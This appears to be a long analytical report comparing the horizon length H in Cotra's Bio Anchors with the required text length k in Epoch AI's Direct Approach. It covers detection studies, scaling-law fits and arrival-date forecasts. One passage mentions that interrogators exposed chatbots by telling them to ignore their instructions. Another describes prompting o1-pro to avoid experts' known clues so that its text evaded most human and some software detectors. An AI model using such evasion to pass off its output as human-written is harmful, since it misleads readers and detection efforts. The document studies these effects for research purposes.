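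Unlike the Direct Approach, the games also let the judge ask questions. Interrogators did best when they wrote something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Schnell shows that choosing questions in response to earlier answers can only help the best possible judge. A judge may therefore need far fewer tokens of conversation than of a finished paper to identify a machine.

So neither being easy to detect nor fooling ordinary people shows whether a chatbot matches human experts. A proper test of the 600-token prediction would need a base model with a known loss, writing without restrictions on its word choices. AI companies could run this test on their own models.

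### Novices, experts and kinds of text

People who often use chatbots for writing are much better at telling machine text from human text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American publications and half written by a model given the same titles. Five people who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and mislabeled 3.3% of the human ones as machine-written. Four people who didn't use them for writing caught 56.7% and mislabeled about half of the human articles. The second group was nearly as confident as the first, with an average rating of 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39.

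Novices and experts read the same articles, so we can compare their slowdowns without knowing the KL divergence. The novices' slowdown was several hundred times the experts'. If novice accuracy was 59%, the top of the margin of error, the factor is still about 40. In the Direct Approach, a fortyfold change in the slowdown changes the compute requirement by about ten orders of magnitude.

The table gives the slowdown that each result implies. The last two rows assume that GPT-4o's text gives an ideal judge as much evidence per token as GPT-4's.

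| Judge | Writer | Tokens read | Correct verdicts | Implied slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?* players | Several chatbots | 30 to 50 | 60–70% | 12 to 86 |
| BERT detector | GPT-2 | 192 | 79% | 100 or more |
| Students shown ten examples | GPT-2 | 192 | 71% | 200 or more |
| Untrained readers | GPT-3 | about 270 | 52% | about 26,000 |
| People who often write with chatbots | GPT-4o | up to 1,300 | 95% | up to 70 |
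| People who don't | GPT-4o | up to 1,300 | 52% | up to 50,000 |

The experts' result fits Epoch AI's median, but partly for the wrong reason. They often recognised words that chatbots use a lot, such as "testament" and "crucial", and formulaic sentences. These habits have little to do with competence, and a base model that imitated journalists well wouldn't have them.

A judge's skill doesn't always carry over to a new model. One expert caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model, because the expert took that model's contractions and slang as signs of a human author. When Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to avoid the experts' known clues, this expert caught none. A majority vote of the five experts still misjudged only one of the study's 300 articles, because they looked for different clues. Automated detectors also varied on the disguised o1-pro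 articles. The commercial detector Pangram caught at least 90% of them, its rival GPTZero 47%, and the open-source Binoculars 7%.

Changing how a model chooses its words can make its text easier for software to detect but harder for people. When Ippolito and colleagues limited GPT-2 to its 40 most likely next tokens, the BERT detector's accuracy rose from 79% to 88%, while people's fell from 71% to 64%. The limit removed odd words that people notice but left a statistical pattern that the software could detect. People are therefore not simply a constant number of times slower than a good detector, because a change that helped the software would then have helped them too.

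Differences between kinds of text are harder to measure, because studies use different models and judges. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites accuracies of 50% to 52% for people's descriptions of themselves and 46.6% for poetry. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably tell human news fragments from those by any of six models. For academic writing, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) describes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of machine-written excerpts and 64% of human ones. Of these judges, the lecturers are the closest to the scientific judges in the Direct Approach, and they did only slightly better than chance. But they read excerpts, while a judge in the method's central case must read several papers' worth of text.

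Longer works may contain evidence that short excerpts don't. *StoryScope* (2026) used 304 narrative features to compare human stories with stories that five models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. Software could still separate human from machine fiction after an editing step had changed the style, scoring 93.9% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. These clues depend on how a whole story develops, so a reader may learn little from the first few hundred tokens and much more later. A slowdown measured on paragraphs could therefore be wrong for a novel or a scientific paper.

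No single constant fits these results. Barnett and Besiroglu define k for a judge with any tools and unlimited time, so the most relevant slowdown is that of the best available experts, using software if it helps them. A slowdown of 53 is still plausible for these experts, but nobody has measured it with scientists reading complete papers written by a base model.

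## Do the two lengths measure the same thing?

The effective horizon length, H, and the required text length, k, both come from a test between two hypotheses, and in one special case they are nearly equal. But the forecasts use them differently, and a forecaster who used one to estimate the other could be wrong by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

H is the average amount of data it takes to become confident about whether a change to a model helped, and k is the average amount it takes to become confident about whether a person or a model wrote a text.

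### A case where they coincide

Neither Cotra nor Barnett and Besiroglu give the following derivation, which only combines their definitions. Let p be the distribution of human text and q a language model that is learning to imitate it. A developer makes a new version, q′, and scores both versions on the same human text. At each token, the developer notes ln(q′/q), which is positive if the new version gave the actual next token a higher probability than the old one did. The average of these scores is the drop in loss:

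average gain per token = KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖q′)

Here KL(p‖q) is the average evidence that a token of human text gives against the model. Now suppose the new version is a perfect imitator, so that q′ = p. The second term vanishes and the score at each token becomes ln(p/q). The ideal judge in the Direct Approach adds exactly this number to the running total when reading human text. At the same 90% confidence,

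H = 1.76 / KL(p‖q) and the ideal judge's k = 1.76 / KL(q‖p)

These two lengths differ only in the direction of the KL divergence. The judge reads the model's text, so the judge's length should be calculated with KL(q‖p), but the Direct Approach's compute formula substitutes KL(p‖q), which H also uses. In the Direct Approach's central case, the divergence is 0.0044 nats per token and both lengths are about 400 tokens.

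Real changes to a model are much smaller than a switch to a perfect imitator, and smaller improvements usually take more data to detect. A change that removed 1% of the remaining divergence would need about 50,000 tokens to reach the judge's stopping point. (An exception is a change that shrinks all the model's errors in the same proportion. The noise then shrinks along with the gain, so the developer could stop much earlier and be just as confident. Adjusting one parameter among billions is nothing like that.)

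The developer also needs far more tokens to detect a gain if it tests the two versions on different texts, because the ordinary variation between texts hides most of the gain. If the loss varies from token to token by about 2 nats, detecting even the switch to a perfect imitator would take roughly 700,000 tokens per version, compared with 400 when both versions are tested on the same text.

This equality holds for H as Cotra defines it, but not for the H in her formula. Under her definition, H for next-token prediction grows as the model improves, from about 13 tokens at Liu's estimate of GPT-4's loss to 400 in the central case. In the formula, H stays near one token because the number of data points already reflects how hard small gains are to detect.

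### Changing one length and not the other

Hilton and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits varied the horizon and kept the standard of performance fixed at 99% accuracy. A judge who knew the correct answers would need to see about 90 labels, on average, to be 90% sure whether they came from a network with that accuracy or from a person who made no mistakes. That number doesn't depend on the horizon used to train the network.

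From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the Direct Approach's text length grew while Bio Anchors' horizon length, H, stayed the same. Developers pretrained both models on next-token prediction, so H was about one token for each. By the Direct Approach's formula, with a slowdown of 53, a judge would need about 180 tokens to identify the best model that could be trained with GPT-2's compute, and about 670 tokens for the best that could be trained with GPT-4's.

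H is therefore a property of the training problem, while k depends on the task and the judge. In Barnett and Besiroglu's chess example, a hypothetical model has a k of 250 moves with a grandmaster as judge, and a beginner might need thousands of moves to notice anything odd. Changing the judge would not affect H, which depends on how the model is trained. If the developer trains it to copy recorded games, it gets feedback on every move, and H is about one move. If the developer rewards it only for winning, H is closer to the length of a game. The finished model has to meet the same standard in both cases.

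The two lengths also affect training compute differently. A longer horizon length H increases the compute needed for each data point without changing the size of the network or the number of data points, while a longer text length k requires both a larger network and more text. Making k ten times longer requires about 870 times as many parameters and 3,700 times as many training tokens.

### A horizon of one token

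The Direct Approach has no term for H because it assumes ordinary pretraining, in which every token is a data point with its own feedback. In Cotra's terms, it sets H at about one token.

With H at one token, Bio Anchors becomes an ordinary estimate for a very large language model, with a compute requirement of 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP. Cotra's central network performs about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. A subjective second is 3 to 4 words of reading, or about 4.7 tokens at the midpoint, so the network performs about 6.4 FLOP per parameter per token. The usual rule for training a language model, 6 × N × D, gives 6. The close match is partly luck, since Cotra's figure is for running a network and the 6 includes the extra work of training it.

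The Direct Approach also gives an estimate of how good such a model would be. With 3.3 × 10^14 parameters and 6.5 × 10^14 training tokens, the scaling law predicts a reducible loss of 0.034 nats per token. A judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 2,700 tokens, half the length of a typical scientific paper, to identify the model. The Direct Approach's central case requires nearly eight times that length and 80,000 times as much compute, because the network has to be 12 times as large and trained on about 7,000 times as much text.

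The two methods explain the difficulty of long tasks differently. In Bio Anchors, long tasks take more compute to train because feedback on them comes late. In the Direct Approach, the model gets feedback on every token, and the extra compute goes toward removing the last small errors from its predictions.

Cotra had already described the connection in 2020, when she listed imitation as a way to shorten H. The goal was behaviour that is "hard to distinguish" from records of human experts, which is very close to the Direct Approach's criterion. She also suggested training a discriminator, a second model that predicts how far an action departs from what a person would do in the same situation.

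A discriminator is a judge used during training, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu's judge only sets the standard for the finished model. If a discriminator read a whole document before giving a single verdict, the model would get feedback once per document, and H would be about as long as the document. H and k could then be close again, but only because the developer chose to train the model on the judge's verdicts. Ordinary pretraining gives more frequent feedback because it scores each token.

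### Can imitation replace long feedback?

A forecaster can leave H at one token and concentrate on k if a model can learn everything it needs by imitating experts one token at a time. But if the model can learn some skills only by acting and waiting for the result, a forecast based on k leaves out some of the training compute.

The case for imitation is that long-range skills affect how well a model predicts individual tokens. A model that can't follow a proof will give too little probability to the steps on the proof's last page, which raises its loss. Training it to predict better therefore puts some pressure on it to learn the skill, even though no one rewards it for completing a proof. In an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett added that skills seem to transfer easily between language tasks, since GPT-4 performed very well on many of them with little specialised training. He thought the transfer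 gap might be much larger for robots moving from simulation to the real world.

Developers have also turned long problems into short ones before. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Villalobos gave this as a reason to lean towards shorter horizons, citing language-model pretraining and expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate the results of its own longer search. Emadi proved that learning from final outcomes alone can take exponentially many examples. This strengthens the argument, because an expert's record usually shows at least some of the steps in between, so a model learning from it doesn't have to repeat all the expert's attempts to find out which steps worked.

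The opposing argument is that written records leave out part of the work. A published paper describes the experiment that worked but includes very little about the three months spent on ones that didn't. A model can learn how scientists present a result from such papers without learning how they chose the problem or decided when to give up.

Even when the record does show a long-range decision, the loss gives it little weight. In the Direct Approach's central case, the evidence against the model is allowed to reach 93 nats over 21,000 tokens. Suppose that ten of those tokens depend on judgement that people get only from long experience, and that the model gives the expert's choice one twentieth of the probability it should have. Each of the ten adds about 3 nats, so together they use about 30 and leave two thirds of the allowance for other mistakes. A developer who reached the target loss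 would therefore not know whether the model had the judgement.

Cotra expected models to be strongest at the skills they practised most often, so she thought a language model would make more errors of logic across a long story than errors of grammar. It is also not obvious that text written by people who already know a subject teaches the quick learning she thought a transformative model would need. It may do so indirectly, since enough textbooks, arguments and corrections contain many examples of people learning, but neither method has a term for how much of this ability a model gains from text.

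The case for imitation is strongest for work that experts have recorded in detail, such as mathematics and programming. It is weaker for running a company or choosing a research programme, where useful feedback may come years later and much of the reasoning is never written down. A forecaster who doubts that imitation is enough can't fix the problem by choosing a longer k, because that requires better predictions of the same text, which may not contain the missing information.

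### Turning tokens into hours

Converting k from tokens to reading time puts it in the same unit as H, so the two can be compared numerically. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* gives k a low end of 2,000 tokens, a median of 21,000 and a high end of 222,000. At 4.7 tokens per second, a person would read these in about 7 minutes, 75 minutes and 13 hours. The shortest time falls in Cotra's short-horizon band and the other two in her medium band. A real judge would read more slowly because scientific papers are technical.

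But someone could also count typing time or research time. A typical paper of 5,600 tokens takes about 20 minutes to read. At Cotra's figure for a good typist, slightly more than one word per second, it would take about an hour to type. The research behind it may have taken months.

For k, only the text in front of the judge counts. H covers everything the model processes before it gets useful feedback, and for a paper that could be almost anything:

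- If the model learns by predicting finished papers, H is about one token.
- If it writes the whole paper and then gets a score, H is at least 5,600 tokens, or 20 minutes.
- If it carries out a project that would take a person 500 hours, takes in data at a human rate throughout, and gets a score only at the end, H is about 8 million tokens.

Cotra's formula gives 8 × 10^33 FLOP for the 20-minute horizon and about 10^37 FLOP for the 500-hour horizon. The required text length is 5,600 tokens in all three cases, so the Direct Approach gives 2 × 10^31 FLOP for each.

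METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures another kind of time. METR (2026) warns that its "time horizon" is the amount of human labour a system can replace, not how long the system can work by itself. Systems usually finish the tasks they can complete much faster than a person would. An hour in METR's sense is therefore an hour of human work, which may involve less data than an hour of reading.

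### Why the central estimates agree

The table uses reading time because it is the simplest conversion. It applies Cotra's central values and a slowdown of 53. The last column gives the horizon length at which Bio Anchors would produce the Direct Approach's figure.

| Length (tokens) | Reading time | Bio Anchors, with H at this length (FLOP) | Direct Approach, with k at this length (FLOP) | H that would match the Direct Approach |
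|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7 minutes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^28 | 0.004 seconds |
| 21,000 | 75 minutes | 3 × 10^34 | 10^35 | 5 hours |
| 222,000 | 13 hours | 3 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^41 | about 2,500 years |

The two estimates are close, for forecasts of this kind, only in the middle row, where they differ by a factor of about four. This does not show that the brain comparison and the scaling law have independently found the right answer, or that H and k are roughly the same thing, because the agreement disappears in the other rows. At the short end, the Bio Anchors estimate is higher by five orders of magnitude, and at the long end it is lower by six. For the estimates to match, H would have to be 0.004 seconds at the short end, which is much less than the time it takes to read one token, and 2,500 years at the long end, which is far outside the range that Cotra considered.

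The curves cross at about 16,000 tokens, where both methods give roughly 2 × 10^34 FLOP. They had to cross somewhere, because one rises in proportion to length and the other as its 6.5th power. The crossing point depends on unrelated constants, such as the brain's computing speed and how slowly people recognise machine-written text. A slowdown of about 10 instead of 53 would move it to 2,200 tokens, and a slowdown of 290 would move it to about 120,000. Epoch AI's staff gave both slowdowns as plausible values, so the central estimates agree largely because the poll's median happened to be 53.

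The figures also estimate slightly different quantities, because Cotra's is a central estimate of the compute needed and the Direct Approach's is an upper bound. To allow for this, Epoch AI later moved its whole distribution closer to 10^25 FLOP, multiplying each value's distance from that point, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths. That lowers the central case from 10^35 to about 10^32 FLOP and moves the crossing point to around 90,000 tokens.

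The two compute estimates also assume methods from different years, 2020 for Cotra and 2023 for Epoch AI. Epoch AI used a rate of algorithmic progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude per year, taken from computer vision research. At that rate, three years of progress would cut Cotra's compute requirement by a factor of about 16. After these adjustments, the figures in the middle row no longer agree especially well.

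Using values of H for k shows how little the two quantities have in common. The median of Cotra's short band is 32 seconds, or about 150 tokens. If k were that short, the Direct Approach estimate would be only 10^21 FLOP, and GPT-2's training compute would have been more than enough for transformative AI. The median of her long band is a year, or about 150 million tokens, which would raise the estimate to 10^60 FLOP. Cotra's own formula gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP for the short horizon and 2 × 10^38 FLOP for the long one.

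Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of H and k. Barnett and Besiroglu's criticism of Bio Anchors doesn't discuss its horizon length. Villalobos, who commented on their paper, studied H at the same institute, but the published summary of that work doesn't mention k. Others have compared only the results. Epoch AI notes that users of its forecasting model can replace the Direct Approach's compute distribution with the one from Bio Anchors. In the same essay, Barnett pointed out that his bound of about 10^35 FLOP was much lower than the evolution anchor's 10^41. He didn't mention the medium-horizon anchor, whose median of 3 × 10^34 is slightly below his bound.

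## How does doubt about each length widen the estimates of compute and arrival date?

A tenfold error in the effective horizon length, H, makes the compute estimate wrong by one order of magnitude, while a tenfold error in the required text length, k, makes it wrong by six and a half orders of magnitude. Doubt about k therefore widens the compute estimate more, even though H ranges over nine orders of magnitude and Epoch AI's 80% interval for k covers only two.

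Measuring each spread as a standard deviation in orders of magnitude makes the two easier to compare. If a distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of its probability lies within one standard deviation of the middle. To combine independent sources of doubt, we add their variances (the squares of their standard deviations).

### The spread within and between horizon bands

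Within each of Cotra's three bands, the horizon length H has a standard deviation of 0.87 orders of magnitude. Most of the doubt about H is over which band is right, and that doubt depends on the weights given to the three neural network anchors.

Cotra's text gives the short band 20% and the long band 15%. Epoch AI's guide reverses these figures, but Cotra's are right, because she puts the total for the three anchors that need the least compute (lifetime, short horizon and genome) at 35%, which works only if the short band gets 20%.

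Cotra treats the long horizon as a cautious default that developers might be able to shorten. If the natural horizon for learning to learn is several months, she finds it quite plausible that they could cut it by two or three orders of magnitude, which would put it in the medium band. Reaching the short band would take a cut of five or six orders of magnitude. She still gives the short band 20%, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training compute.

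With Cotra's weights, the horizon length H has a standard deviation of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and differences between the bands account for 86% of the variance. Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights on the short and long bands. This leaves the standard deviation unchanged but raises the geometric mean of H from about 5 hours to 15, which triples the typical compute estimate.

### Was H really the biggest uncertainty?

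Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty about the neural network anchors. By its effect on compute, it probably wasn't.

Training compute grows faster than model size, because a larger network also needs more data. A network ten times as large takes 63 times as much compute to train, which is 1.8 orders of magnitude more, or two orders if data grows in proportion to parameters, as Cotra concluded from the Chinchilla results in 2022. A standard deviation of 1.3 orders in model size would therefore widen the compute estimate as much as all her doubt about H. She allowed about three orders on either side for how much larger or smaller than the brain a transformative model might be. Even if she meant that as a 95% range, its standard deviation is 1.5 orders, so her doubt about model size widens the estimate more than her doubt about H does.

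Cotra's adjustment for low compute levels gives another way to check how much H widens the compute estimate. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough for TAI, somebody would already have built it, because DeepMind's AlphaStar used that much and cost only about $1 million. She therefore set the probability of any lower requirement to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher compute levels. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution. A bell-shaped distribution centred on 10^31 FLOP would lose that much if its standard deviation were about 4.5 orders of magnitude. Within the short-horizon band, H has a standard deviation of only 0.87 orders. Subtracting its variance leaves a standard deviation of about 4.4 orders, which must come from the brain estimate, the size of the network and the scaling law.

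If the other two bands are just as wide, H accounts for about 22% of the variance across all three. This share is sensitive to Cotra's rounding and would be about a third if the true loss were 5%. But even putting half the weight on the short band, half on the long band and none on the medium one would give H a standard deviation of only 3.1 orders of magnitude.

Cotra's explanation of the genome anchor fits this result. She says its distribution is narrower than those of the neural network anchors mainly because its parameter count is less uncertain.

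Cotra's remark makes more sense as a description of how little anyone knew about H. The brain estimate starts from synapse counts and measured firing rates, but for H she had only arguments about which kinds of feedback a developer might be able to use.

The choice of horizon also has little effect on the centre of the forecast. Astral Codex Ten points out that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor (hours to days) barely changes the model's estimates, because the higher and lower anchors cancel out. Averaging the logarithms of Cotra's six medians with her weights gives 10^34.6 FLOP, close to the medium-horizon median of 10^34.5. The choice has more effect on the tails. A later review of forecasts by Epoch AI describes estimates running from 10^24 FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 at the high end of the evolution anchor.

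### Text length, the judge and the scaling law

The Direct Approach's estimate is even wider, although it has no anchors to weigh against one another. Epoch AI gives separate distributions for k, the constants of the scaling law and the slowdown factor. The table shows roughly how much each contributes to the width, using a linear approximation around the central case of 10^35 FLOP.

| Source of doubt | Standard deviation of the input | Resulting spread in compute (orders of magnitude) | Share of variance |
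|---|---|---|---|
| Required text length, k | 0.80 orders | 5.2 | 42% |
| Slowdown factor, s | 0.71 orders | 4.6 | 33% |
| Exponents α and β | 0.05 each | 4.1 | 25% |
| All three | | 8.1 | 100% |

The first two standard deviations follow from Epoch AI's published percentiles, and the formula multiplies each by 6.5. The requirement is sensitive to the exponents α and β because the central case involves so many parameters and tokens. Raising α by 0.01 lowers the requirement by about half an order of magnitude, and raising β by 0.01 lowers it by about two thirds of an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's doubt about the constants A and B adds only about a tenth of an order of magnitude.

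A total standard deviation of 8.1 orders of magnitude implies an 80% range from about 10^25 to 10^45 FLOP. The true range extends further above the central estimate than below it, because lowering β by one standard deviation raises the requirement by four orders of magnitude, while raising β by the same amount lowers the requirement by less than three.

Doubt about k alone therefore widens the compute estimate more than twice as much as doubt about H does in Bio Anchors. The two effects would be equal only if a forecaster knew k to within a factor of three, with an 80% interval from about 7,000 to 61,000 tokens.

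The judge's skill matters almost as much as the text length, because the formula uses only the ratio of k to s. Measuring s could narrow the forecast, whereas k is partly a decision about what counts as transformative. Barnett and Besiroglu expected experiments to reduce the uncertainty by several orders of magnitude. If an experiment determined s exactly, the 80% range would shrink from about 21 orders of magnitude to 17, which is consistent with their prediction but still too wide to be of much use.

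The table also assumes that k and s are independent, which is doubtful. If judges miss most of the evidence, passing a short test shows little about a model's competence, so a forecaster who believes in a high slowdown should also require a longer text. The two errors would then partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of k and s, their combined contribution would fall from 7.0 to 4.9 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI doesn't describe any correlation between its two distributions.

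### What a new fit does to the central case

In 2024, Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues refitted the Chinchilla law to data they had extracted from one of DeepMind's charts. Their *Chinchilla Scaling* gives these constants:

| | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's fit | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| 2024 refit | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

With the same text length and slowdown, the central requirement falls from 10^35 FLOP to about 3 × 10^32, a factor of 400. Nearly all of the reduction comes from using less data, since the best model has half as many parameters as before but trains on about one two-hundredth as many tokens.

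The new exponents also make the method less sensitive to text length. Ten times as much text now requires about 400,000 times as much compute, instead of three million times. The contribution of k falls from 5.2 orders of magnitude to 4.5, and that of s falls from 4.6 to 4.0.

Both fits describe the same training runs, but they differ greatly in the central case because it lies far outside the data. The refit also shows a weakness in how Epoch AI represents its uncertainty. Its standard deviation for B is 25, but the refit raises B by nearly 1,700. Changing β alone would have lowered the requirement by 4.4 orders of magnitude, and the larger B cancels a good part of that. A model that varies the constants independently will therefore include many combinations that don't fit the data.

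### How each method trims its spread

Both methods then adjust their distributions, mostly at the low end. Cotra's adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, which moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. It removed less than 5% of each of the other anchors, except the short-horizon one. The adjustment hardly reduces the uncertainty about H, because a medium or long horizon already implies far more compute than anyone had used.

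Cotra gave a 10% probability to every anchor being too low. She thought someone could defend raising this to 25%, but could not see how anyone would justify 50%. Her model counts cases where every anchor is too low as no TAI before 2100.

The Direct Approach needs a larger correction at the low end, because roughly a tenth of its distribution lies below 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run in 2023. Cutting off everything below that point would oddly imply that 10^25 FLOP was certainly too little but slightly more was quite likely to be enough. Barnett and Besiroglu instead model TAI as arriving at random, at a rate that rises with the size of the largest training run.

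In the later version, Epoch AI makes this rate proportional to compute to the power 0.3 and scales it so that a run of the required size produces TAI after about a year on average. It then updates on eight years without TAI at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. This update cuts the probability of a 10^25 FLOP requirement to about 22% of its original value, before the whole distribution is rescaled to total 100%. The probability of a 10^28 requirement falls to 82% of its original value, and that of the central case, 10^35, stays almost the same.

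Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI also multiplies each value's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths. This reduces the spread from 8.1 orders of magnitude to 5.8, with k now contributing 3.7 and the slowdown 3.3.

This narrowing doesn't come from new information about k or the judge. The rule also fits poorly with Epoch AI's view that the bound is probably too high by a few orders of magnitude at most, because it lowers a bound of 10^28 FLOP by less than one order and a bound of 10^45 FLOP by nearly six. A fixed reduction of three orders would also have brought the central case down to about 10^32 FLOP, without changing the spread. The proportional rule makes sense only if a higher bound is likely to be further above the true requirement. That is plausible, since a developer facing a bound of 10^45 FLOP would have more reason to look for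 another method. But Epoch AI doesn't argue for it or explain the choice of five sevenths.

### From compute to dates

The median arrival dates in the published forecasts differ by more than twenty years. The figures for Bio Anchors and Cotra's revision come from Epoch AI's review, and those for the Direct Approach come from Epoch AI's own model.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | TAI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
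|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Cotra's revision (2022) | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 | 15% | 60% | 97% |
| Direct Approach | 2025 | 2029 | 2084 | 57% | 85% | 91% |

The Direct Approach gives a wider range of compute estimates than Bio Anchors, but its 10th percentile and median arrival dates are only four years apart, compared with 21 years in Bio Anchors. Epoch AI projects that effective compute will grow more than tenfold a year in the 2020s, so several orders of magnitude of uncertainty about compute add only a few years of uncertainty about the arrival date. Growth slows as spending, hardware and algorithms approach their limits, so the probability of arrival rises by only six percentage points in the half-century after 2050, and the 90th percentile is 55 years after the median.

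In Bio Anchors, the spread in dates comes entirely from the spread in compute, because Cotra used single values for the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought this made the model overconfident. The 2022 revision used the same framework, but its median date is 12 years earlier, mainly because Cotra had lowered the bar for what counts as TAI and come to think that training with short horizons was more likely to be enough.

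### Tournament forecasts in the Direct Approach

Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tested how much growth matters by changing it while keeping the compute requirement fixed. The test used predictions from a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. The tournament's questions covered algorithmic progress and spending but not k or the slowdown.

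| Inputs | Median year | TAI by 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults at the time | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% |

The biggest cause of the delay was lower forecasts of growth in spending on the largest training run. Epoch AI expected this spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year, the superforecasters by 6% to 11%, and the experts by 6% to 20%. Algorithmic progress contributed almost as much to the delay. The expert figures come from only 14 to 19 answers per question.

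These spending forecasts look much too low. In the comments on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Kokotajlo noted that the median forecaster expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million. The post cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022.

The forecasters didn't believe the model's output either. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave TAI by 2070 a probability of 3.75% and the experts 16%, with TAI defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Most of their scepticism must therefore be about something other than growth in compute, such as the compute requirement or whether enough compute would transform the economy.

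Epoch AI raised its growth estimates in October 2023, and its median arrival date is now 2029 instead of 2036. It also changed other parts of the model that year, so the new growth estimates may not explain the whole difference.

### Does the requirement matter more than growth?

People who have worked with these models disagree about this. Kokotajlo, in the same comments, called the compute requirement by far the most important input to Bio Anchors. He got a median of around 2030 by changing only the distribution for that requirement to one he found reasonable. The reply was that growth matters a great deal to anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution, because the tournament's inputs move her median from about 2050 to about 2090.

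Astral Codex Ten attributes the model's late date to its growth assumptions. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 show 10.7-fold growth. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the expected 30%. With the newer growth figures, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030. On this view, the differences between horizons matter little in a forecast that covers twelve orders of magnitude. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

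The next table holds growth fixed to show what each length contributes. It starts Bio Anchors from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and the Direct Approach from the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 implied by Epoch AI's estimates of spending and hardware prices. It uses Cotra's medians for the three horizon bands and, for k, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles with a slowdown of 53, after the five-sevenths adjustment. Growth never slows in this calculation, so the later dates are probably too early.

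| Length | Compute required (FLOP) | Date at 3.6-fold growth a year | Date at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 32 seconds | 10^31 | 2034 | 2027 |
| H = 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 2040 | 2031 |
| H = 1 year | 10^38 | 2046 | 2034 |
| k = 2,000 tokens | 3 × 10^27 | 2027 | 2025 |
| k = 21,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10^32 | 2035 | 2030 |
| k = 222,000 tokens | 9 × 10^36 | 2044 | 2034 |

Going from the short horizon to the long one delays the date by about 13 years at the slower rate and 7 at the faster. Going from the low value of k to the high one delays it by 17 and 9 years, respectively. Reducing the judge's slowdown relative to the ideal from 53 times to 10 delays the central date by 6 and 3 years.

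Changing the growth rate moves the middle horizon's date by nine years and the central text length's date by about six. So neither side of the argument is right at every growth rate. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the choice of H or k can move the date more than the mistake about growth did. At 10.7-fold a year, even seven orders of magnitude of doubt about compute adds only seven years of doubt about the date, and the horizon bands look unimportant.

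An error in either length shifts the arrival date more if growth in effective compute slows before developers reach the requirement. On Cotra's assumptions, with a $1 billion training run in 2025, spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP in the early 2040s. Until then, each further order of magnitude of effective compute takes about two and a half years. Afterwards, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, and each order of magnitude takes about four years. An error of one order of magnitude in the requirement therefore moves the date by about two and a half years near the short band's median, which falls in the period of fast growth, and by four years or more near the long band's median.

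## How do the two lengths compare with the length of tasks AI can now complete?

Nobody has measured H or k well, but METR has been measuring a third length since 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has a given chance of success. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

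METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It averages their successful times, has a model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

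### From two hours to a week

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this task length doubles every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 was close to this, at 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*).

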